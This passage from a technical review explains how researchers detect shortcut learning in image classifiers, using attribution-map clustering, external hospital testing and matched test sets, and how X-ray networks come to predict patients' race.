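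Clustering the horse photographs instead of their attribution maps produced only one group. The tag covers few pixels, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a map if the classifier relies on it.

### A shortcut that manual inspection had missed

The aeroplane result is more impressive because the researchers had already looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with this one. SpRAy found large eigengaps, and one small cluster contained maps that were bright along the top and bottom edges of the image.

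The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips above and below the photograph. The network had learned to treat these strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by making the images square in other ways. The average aeroplane score fell with every alternative, most when they filled the strips with random noise and least when they used sky blue. On photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score, and strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides. The shortcut thus came partly from how the researchers had prepared the images, so an auditor who looked only at the original photographs would not have seen it.

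The Fisher vector classifier also relied on plain background in the upper part of aeroplane pictures. The researchers could see this when they plotted the attribution maps in two dimensions, but it was much less clear from the eigengaps.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can read the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet, a standard training collection, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. Anders, Marinč and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks the classes by how clearly their attribution maps separate into clusters. They described it in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019) and published an expanded version in 2022 as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

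The score divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. If the maps lie along a line, with one cluster at 0 and 2 and the other at 10 and 12, the cluster averages are 1 and 11 and the overall average is 6. The spread between clusters is 5² + 5² = 50, the spread within them is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the score is 12.5. If one cluster is at 0 and 6 and the other at 6 and 12, the score is only 0.5. Anders and colleagues averaged the score over clusterings with 2 to about 30 clusters, so they didn't have to choose the right number.

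They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and inspected the classes with high scores. These are some of the clusters they considered suspicious:

| Class | What the cluster had in common |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark in the lower left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle of the image |
| Stole | The heads of shop mannequins |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
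| Laptop | Computer-drawn lids, all seen from the same angle |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

Some of these are clearer shortcuts than others. A laptop lid is part of a laptop, so the problem there is that the collection contains many near-copies of one picture. The torsos were only the third most distinct cluster for swimming trunks, after two clusters of ordinary pictures, so someone who inspected only the top cluster would have missed them.

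Anders and colleagues also went through 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They checked the scores against their own judgement, because no list of ImageNet's real shortcuts exists. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two groups it was little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained a suspicious cue.

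A cluster shows that a group of maps is similar, but not how much the model depends on what they highlight. Anders and colleagues pasted several of the cues they had found onto photographs from 100 classes. The cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse, but to their surprise, the garbage-truck watermark barely reduced it. Attribution maps can highlight a watermark that a network hardly uses, as Clark and colleagues later found with cats and dogs, and clustering the maps does not correct this. Adding or removing the cue to test its effect is therefore a necessary part of the method.

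### Models trained without labels

Many developers now take a large model trained on images without task labels and train a small classifier on its representations, the numbers it produces for each image. If the large model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on it too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues investigated this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

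A model trained without labels has no "horse" output to explain, so BiLRP explains similarity instead. It takes two images that the model represents as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image. Like SpRAy, BiLRP needs no list of concepts, but the researchers read the explanations themselves instead of clustering them.

One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and their captions. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. The scans came from two collections. The classifier was correct on every test scan from the first, which had no COVID-19 cases. On the second, which had both positive and negative cases, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans, though there were only 25. For pairs of positive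 scans, BiLRP traced the similarity to written annotations that appeared on both images.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in three general-purpose models. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. All three models matched photographs of fish by the people in them. The researchers then measured accuracy on test images where these cues no longer helped, by adding the logo to every truck and by keeping only fish photographs with people in them:

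| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy with the logo. This fits the explanations, which showed the other two models matching the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the models and their training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture makes that easy. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, for which text and faces are useful.

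Their last case was a simple program that detects factory defects by comparing a product's image with images of good products. It missed 4% of the defects. After the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out fine grain, it missed 26%. Pixel maps had shown relevance mostly on the real defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. When the researchers divided the relevance by frequency as well as by position, they saw that the background part came from the fine grain. Pixel maps alone could not have shown this, just as they could not show the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

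### What pixel clusters miss

The standard version of SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best for cues that stay in one place. In a map with only four cells, if a tag lights up the lower left cell for one photograph and the lower right cell for another, the two maps are as far apart as the maps of two unrelated cues. This is probably why the horse tags formed separate clusters for upright and wide photographs. Anders and colleagues proposed a distance that compares the arrangement of bright points within each map, so that moving or rotating a shape makes no difference. This distance is of little use for a cue without a definite shape.

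Colour shortcuts are also difficult to detect. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of a different digit for each network. Because they knew that colour was the shortcut, they kept the relevance of red, green and blue separate instead of adding the three together, as is usual and as they had done on ImageNet. SpRAy still missed the shortcut in one network, which often mistook coloured digits for eights, because the network's maps for eights did not form distinct clusters.

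A shortcut must also affect enough images for clustering to separate them. Anders and colleagues linked each ImageNet map to its 10 nearest neighbours, in classes of about 1,300 images. If only five images have a watermark, each of their maps can have at most four neighbours within the group and at least six outside it. A group therefore needs at least 11 images to stand apart completely. Clustering would also miss a tag that appeared in the same corner of every horse photograph, because the maps would all look alike and none would form a separate cluster, although anyone who opened a single map would see the bright corner.

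### Clustering concepts instead of pixels

Position matters less in the deeper layers of a network, where a neuron may respond to a mannequin's head wherever it appears. Anders and colleagues found the bare torsos by clustering the relevance of such neurons. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a more recent version, called prototypical concept-based explanations. For each image, the method records the highest relevance that each neuron reaches at any position, which discards the position itself. It then clusters the resulting lists of values and treats the centre of each cluster as a typical way of reaching the decision. One cluster consisted entirely of images with a band-aid. A person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster represents a shortcut or a legitimate but rare case.

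Researchers still mostly check these methods on easy examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy with either pixel maps or concept-level maps, and illustrates it with handwritten zeros, half of them red. The maps form two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. Auditors can't expect a shortcut to appear in anywhere near half of a class.

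*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the final judgement. It traces how concepts inside an image network feed into one another, and flags those that support a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The method needs no human annotation of the concepts, but it does need some knowledge of what unbiased data would look like. Its criterion also differs from a person's judgement. Water appears with boats almost everywhere, so the method would probably not flag the boat classifier that relied on water.

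*S²COPE* (2026) automates the naming. Its language model describes patterns in images, and for a collection of skin photographs it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without any information about artifacts. This phrase matches the coloured patches that appear mostly beside harmless moles in the collection. Pasting a patch onto correctly classified pictures of malignant growths caused the classifier to misclassify 74.9% of them. Of the images that the program picked out using these concepts, 95.5% contained a patch, and it found 83.4% of all the images with one. However, the researchers used existing patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter by. An auditor looking for an unknown artifact would have no such labels, and would have to read through the phrases and recognize the orange marker as a problem.

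## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers that failed at other hospitals

Testing a model on images from another hospital can show that it relies on a shortcut, even one that nobody can name. A model that relies on something peculiar to the places that supplied its training images will probably do worse elsewhere. An auditor who reads through clusters or phrases, by contrast, has to recognize the shortcut when it appears.

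During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published dozens of classifiers that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The X-rays of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

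According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, the team suspected from the start that the classifiers might be recognizing which dataset a film came from instead of the disease. Training data for such a new disease were scarce, and the researchers expected this kind of "worst-case confounding". They could not tell from this suspicion alone which features of a film the classifiers were using.

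Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes an audit of hundreds of models. The researchers built a model representative of the published ones and made small adjustments to it, because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions. Performance dropped on new datasets, and the researchers then tried to identify the shortcuts. Attribution maps and generated images pointed to text markers on the films, the image borders and the patient's position. An engineer whose concept set listed only signs of lung disease would not have tested for any of these.

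### Why recognizing the hospital is enough for a high score

An earlier pneumonia study lets us calculate how much a model can gain from knowing where an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

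A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Zech and colleagues then ranked the Mount Sinai and NIH test films by hospital alone, without looking at the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. The arithmetic is simple. If every Mount Sinai film gets a higher score than every NIH film, and films from the same hospital tie, then

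AUC = (p + q) / 2

Here p is the share of the pneumonia films that came from Mount Sinai, and q is the share of the other films that came from NIH. In the test set, p was about 0.92 and q about 0.80, which gives an AUC of 0.86. When all the positive films come from one source and all the negative films from another, p and q are both 1, and a model can reach a perfect AUC by recognizing the source.

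The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The AUC on the combined films was higher because many of its pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank most of those pairs correctly.

A second network, trained to recognize the hospital, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the films from each of these two hospitals. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

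A network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test films. Zech and colleagues found the reason only after looking through the images by hand. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model built for this hospital could have used these differences between the images as a shortcut.

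To check that the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals had led the network to rely on a shortcut, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
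| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, the network did better on the hospitals it was trained on, and the gap between its performance there and at Indiana widened. The fall in the last column is less certain than it looks because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced group ran from 0.645 to 0.819.

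### Hip fractures and matched patients

Some of the same researchers later studied how much of a model's performance came from such cues. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system. They trained models to predict 20 things from the image: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner and 0.78 for detecting fractures.

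To find out whether the fracture model used such information about patients and procedures, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set. They kept every film with a fracture and chose fracture-free films from patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects:

| How the fracture-free films were chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
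| Matched on all the patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

When everything was matched, the model did no better than guessing. An auditor who had matched only for age and sex, a common precaution, would have missed the problem.

This test did not involve a new hospital. Its weakness, which concept tests share, is that the researchers could match only on variables somebody had recorded. But it explained more than a drop in performance would have, because they could tell that the model depended on a particular group of variables, though not which one mattered most.

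The result does not hold for fracture detection in general. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a model that another team had built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, which makes the test easier to pass. But the Australian model was also trained on about twice as many films, with a much higher proportion of fractures, and it zoomed in on the hip joint before making a prediction. Scanner information is more useful to a model that detects fractures poorly, and the Mount Sinai model had only 572 films with a fracture to train on, all shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels.

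### Pooling hospitals can create a shortcut

Training on films from several hospitals, which seems an obvious remedy, can produce a shortcut that no single hospital's data contained. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays to train two versions of each model, one on a single collection and the other on that collection plus a second. They tested both versions on new films from the two collections, which gave the second version an advantage because it had trained on films from both.

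The study divided the test films into four groups, sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. For example, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the healthy and 85% of the sick patients at one hospital, but 95% of the healthy and 30% of the sick at the other, has a worst-group accuracy of 30%.

Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 combinations of disease and hospitals, or 43%. Compton and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common a disease is at each hospital. Within one hospital, all the films share the hospital's appearance, so it cannot predict who is sick. Once films from both hospitals are pooled, a model can predict disease from features that mark a film as coming from the hospital where the disease is more common.

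The researchers tested this explanation by working out which patients such a shortcut would help. It would be right about sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the first set of patients and fell for the second. Better medical reasoning should not make a model less accurate for any group, so this is good evidence of a shortcut. The researchers did not have to know which image features made up the hospital's appearance.

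The shortcut may not be anything a person could name. Compton and colleagues cut an 8 × 8 pixel square from the middle of each X-ray, enlarged it and trained a network on it. The network identified with 99.6% accuracy which of two pairs of collections an X-ray belonged to. The disease models' activations also separated hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training data.

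The researchers also tried removing healthy patients' X-rays until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but the pooled model then beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had already helped, probably because it discarded data.

### How to read a drop, and the lack of one

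A classifier's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. The patients may be less seriously ill, which makes the disease harder to see, or the hospital may define the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted a film as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Most of the Mount Sinai films also showed inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

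Performance drops are also very common. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external test sets, 24% of them by more than 10%. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The evidence was stronger for the COVID-19 classifiers because the way their data was assembled gave them a shortcut to learn.

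A model whose AUC drops at a new hospital may still do better there than the alternatives. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network lost more AUC in Indiana than the two networks trained on one hospital each, but it still scored highest, at 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725. The Indiana films included so few cases of pneumonia that this order could be due to chance. The drop did show that the jointly trained network's earlier AUC of 0.931 was a misleading estimate of how well it could detect pneumonia.

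The more dangerous error is to treat a steady score across hospitals as proof that a model is sound. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might do well at every site where the test X-rays include treated patients, but fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. Portable scanners pose a similar risk for pneumonia, since staff use them for patients who are too ill to move. Networks can also recognize a patient's race from X-rays taken at other hospitals, so a shortcut based on race need not lower the score there either.

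A better external test would therefore vary the stage of treatment and the type of scanner as well as the hospital. But someone has to think of those variations, so the test has part of the same problem as a concept list. When the model's performance drops, an auditor can group its new errors and look for what they have in common, though she must still name each group.

### How often researchers test elsewhere

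Most medical models never undergo even the simple version of this test. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) found external validation, meaning a test in a setting not used in development, in 302 of 1,263 studies (24%). The yearly number rose from 58 in 2021 to 93 in 2023, but the number of studies that only developed a model or prototype also rose, from 184 to 274.

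Reviews from 2026 give similar figures for some kinds of imaging. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found external data in 11 of 40 studies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found an external test in 2 of 61. The dental figure is striking because those studies were about explaining models, and their explanations seldom covered images from other sources.

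*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate of external validation, 75.8% of 91 brain and spine imaging studies published in 2025. Practice may be improving, but the paper's search required terms such as "external validation", "generalizability" or "bias", so it probably favoured studies that had done external validation.

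Researchers also differ in what they call an external test. Of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), 40 had an external test, but most of those used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the one used for training. If two editions share scanners or preparation steps, a shortcut learned from one can still work on the other. Few studies tested on patients from independent hospitals.

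Products on the market are harder to assess. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices and stated that there had been none for 24.1%. These studies may not have tested the device at a new hospital, and the documents often don't specify whether they did. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found study locations for only 18.4% of 691 devices, with a median of four sites. For the rest, a hospital considering a device cannot tell from the summary whether it has been tested on X-rays from a similar hospital.

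## The signal behind race prediction from chest X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally consider close to impossible, and nobody has fully worked out what in the image allows this. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) established the result in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They then tested possible explanations one by one, in effect running a concept audit, but did not find the signal the networks were using.

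They treated race as a social, political and legal construct and used patients' self-reported race. Their X-ray networks learned to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients in three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays of the chest and other body parts, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Unlike the COVID-19 classifiers, these networks did not fail at new hospitals. A network trained on the Boston films had an AUC for Black patients of 0.96 at Stanford and 0.98 at Emory.

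The finding matters for diagnosis because a model that can recognize race might use it as a shortcut. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had found that models wrongly declared Black patients healthy more often than other patients. If race recognition contributes to such errors, a radiologist looking at the same film could not tell.

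### The explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

The researchers tested most of their explanations by measuring how well a suspected variable predicts race by itself, by checking whether the network can still predict race when that variable is held constant or removed from the image, or by doing both.

| Suspected source | AUC from the variable alone | AUC of the image network without it |
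|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar index |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54, or 0.61 with age | not tested |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.95 for Black patients with no disease finding |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | not tested |
| Bone density | 0.50 from average tissue brightness | 0.95–0.96 with the brightest pixels clipped |

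None of the variables predicts race nearly as well as the networks do. However, a network trained on Boston films with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding part of it, which could account for some of the drop, but disease may contribute more to the prediction than the labels alone suggest.

The researchers also degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shading and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until very little of the picture was left. Networks trained on high-pass images still recognized race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the predictions were better than chance.

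The signal was not confined to one part of the film. When the researchers divided the films into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole film. Covering the areas highlighted by attribution maps lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Networks trained on films from a single scanner model or a single hospital site still recognized race.

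An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a weaker signal, with an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the result may have been weaker because Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other collections and retrained only its last layers.

### What the tests rule out

The tests make it very unlikely that the networks depend on one localized marker, such as a tag in the corner, or on one band of image frequencies. They also show that the networks can predict race without differences between scanners, and that recorded body size and disease are not enough to predict it.

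A recorded variable can predict race poorly even when the anatomy it summarizes predicts race better in an X-ray. Body-mass index is a single number computed from height and weight, but an X-ray shows how fat and muscle are distributed. A disease label records whether a condition is present, while the X-ray also shows how far it has progressed.

Removing one suspect at a time also fails if the network combines many weak cues. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve of the same width in two racial groups, with slightly different averages, and the cues are otherwise unrelated. If one cue alone has an AUC of a, then n such cues together have

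AUC = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(a))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a = 0.60, ten cues give an AUC of 0.79, thirty give 0.92 and sixty-six give 0.98. Removing one of the sixty-six lowers the AUC from 0.980 to 0.979, and removing half lowers it to 0.93.

Real cues overlap, so a network would need more of them than in this example, but the example shows why every removal test could come out negative even if every suspected cue contributed. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Their combined test, which gave 0.65, covered only variables that hospitals had recorded. Testing the rest of this explanation would require finding the other cues and removing them together.

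### Grey values

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. This left 255 numbers per X-ray, excluding pure black, and no information about where any pixel was. A program that combines many decision trees could still separate Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

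The AUC of 0.77 comes from pooling MIMIC-CXR with films from three other academic centres. The AUC was 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other centres' films together. Pooling may have created a shortcut like the one Zech and colleagues found with pneumonia, because about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR films were of Black patients, compared with 40% of the rest. By the formula used earlier for hospitals and pneumonia, ranking films only by whether they came from MIMIC-CXR would give an AUC of about 0.63. If the grey values reveal a film's source, some of the 0.77 reflects the source and not the patient.

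Grey values probably carry some information about race apart from this. The AUC was 0.67 on films from one scanner model, and 0.67 again when Burns and colleagues kept only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 whose films had the same tube voltage and similar exposure. But the individual figures are rough. Another test with the same voltage and similar exposure gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

A network that saw the full images reached 0.99, so grey values explain at most a modest part of that performance. Burns and colleagues note that the pixel counts reflect a patient's build, since a larger body changes the proportions of light and dark pixels. Their result therefore shows where some of the information is, but not whether it comes from the patient's body, the equipment or something else.

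### How staff take the X-ray

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take and process a film influences race prediction, and that correcting for these technical parameters reduces underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the position from which the film is taken as a major contributor to the signal. Patients who cannot stand often face the X-ray machine, while others stand with their backs to it. If one position is more common in one racial group, it predicts race a little.

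Lotter's finding gives reason to doubt an assumption that Gichoya and colleagues made. They argued that staff in Boston and at Stanford imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". The finding does not contradict their single-scanner test, because staff can use one scanner in several positions and with several settings.

However, position alone cannot explain an AUC above 0.95. If staff took 60% of one group's films from the front and 40% of the other's, knowing the position would give an AUC of only 0.60. Burns and colleagues found that their full-image network kept an AUC of 0.99 on films from one scanner model with the same voltage and similar exposure. Voltage and exposure are therefore not necessary for recognizing race, though the researchers did not hold position constant.

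A program that describes differences between images in words has since given a similar answer. In *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model captions small samples from two groups of X-rays, a second proposes differences between the groups, and a third checks each proposal against all the films. Applied to race, the program attributed the networks' predictions to how the films were taken, not to anatomy. This is best read as a hypothesis, because on 57 pairs of groups with a known difference, the program's top answer was right 47% of the time, and on the hardest pairs 23%.

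### Heart ultrasound

In heart ultrasound, other differences between patients may account for nearly all of a network's ability to predict race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race.

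They then built training sets in which sex and race were linked to different degrees. At one extreme, half of the White and half of the non-White patients were men. At the other, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women. The AUC for race was 0.57 when sex was balanced and rose towards 0.84 as the link became complete, because a network that recognized sex could then "predict" race. They found a similar pattern with age. Across these experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, while the AUCs for sex and age barely changed when they varied the racial mix.

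A simple statistical model given only the patients' other illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62. The video network trained at Cedars-Sinai reached 0.59. Medical differences between the groups are enough to explain the network's performance, although this does not prove that the network used them.

The same explanation does not carry over directly to chest X-rays. Predicting race from the recorded differences gave a score of 0.65, while the networks scored above 0.95 and did about as well within each age group and each sex. The two studies need not conflict, because the answer may differ between kinds of image, and Duffy and colleagues say they cannot generalize beyond ultrasound. Their experiment shows that a network can appear to recognize race when it is recognizing something linked to race in its training data, and an X-ray contains many more such features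 than hospitals record.

### Encoding race and using it

The important question for patients is whether a network trained to find disease, rather than to predict race, uses race in its diagnoses. Such a network can encode race, like any other concept, in its activations without using it to diagnose.

In *Reading Race*, an early version of the race study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks trained for other tasks encode race. They trained one network to detect disease and another to recognize individual patients across films, then froze both and trained a new final layer on each to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86 with the disease network and 0.83 with the patient-recognition network. They concluded that models trained for other tasks may learn to recognize race without anyone intending it. They also mention an earlier study in which a model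 for grading knee arthritis could not identify race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why this test reveals so little. They repeated it on CheXpert with four frozen networks, two of which had never seen an X-ray:

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
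| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A new layer trained to recognize race did as well on features from a network trained on everyday photographs as on features from the disease networks. The photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, so the layer learned to recognize race from general-purpose features. A high score on this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race in diagnosis.

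A model can encode information without using it. Suppose a model has two activations, a and b, its disease score is a + b, and race is readable from a − b. One patient has activations (3, 1) and another has (1, 3). Their values for race are 2 and −2, so a new layer could easily tell them apart, but both have a disease score of 4. In a concept test, the concept vector for race is at right angles to the gradient of the disease score, so moving along it does not change the diagnosis.

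Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs of use by training a network to predict disease, race and sex together. They examined the main directions in which its activations varied and found that disease, race and sex mostly lay along different ones, much as in the two-number example. The network was also no better at diagnosis than one trained on disease alone, which suggests that race adds little useful information.

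They then drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and the same rates of disease, and compared errors between the groups. For the label "no finding", meaning the film shows no disease, the false positive rate for Black patients at Stanford fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for other patients. The apparent bias had come largely from the make-up of the original test set.

For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a difference remained. The Stanford model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and it also gave Black patients fewer false alarms. A model that used race to estimate how common the disease is would produce this pattern, because effusion was less common among Black patients in the training data (33% of films, compared with 41% for White patients). Glocker and colleagues point out that label errors could also produce it. They found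 no strong evidence that the models use race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak link.

In 2024, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This account of the result comes from Everyday AI's republished version of MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The researchers suggest that these models may use "demographic shortcuts" that lead to wrong results for women, Black people and other groups.

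The two studies address different questions, so both results can be correct. Yang and colleagues compared models and found that those that encode race more strongly also tend to have more unequal accuracy across groups. There would be no obvious reason for this if models generally encoded race without using it, but the correlation can have another cause, such as a training method that increases both. Glocker and colleagues examined individual models and found that unequal error rates can arise without any use of race. A model could also use race and still make errors at equal rates. To find out whether a particular model uses race, someone has to change the racial signal in an image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

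### Cropping the image

Some of the newer studies still measure encoding. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on MIMIC-CXR, froze it and added a layer to predict race. They wanted to know whether preparing the films differently would reduce the racial signal. Cropping keeps a rectangle around the lungs, and masking blanks out everything beyond a margin around them. These are the average AUCs over five runs:

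| Preparation | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

The race figures are well below the 0.86 in the 2021 preprint. Sutariya and Petersen used only films taken from the front or back, kept one film per patient, and rotated and flipped the training images to vary them, any of which may have weakened the signal. They did not test which of these choices mattered.

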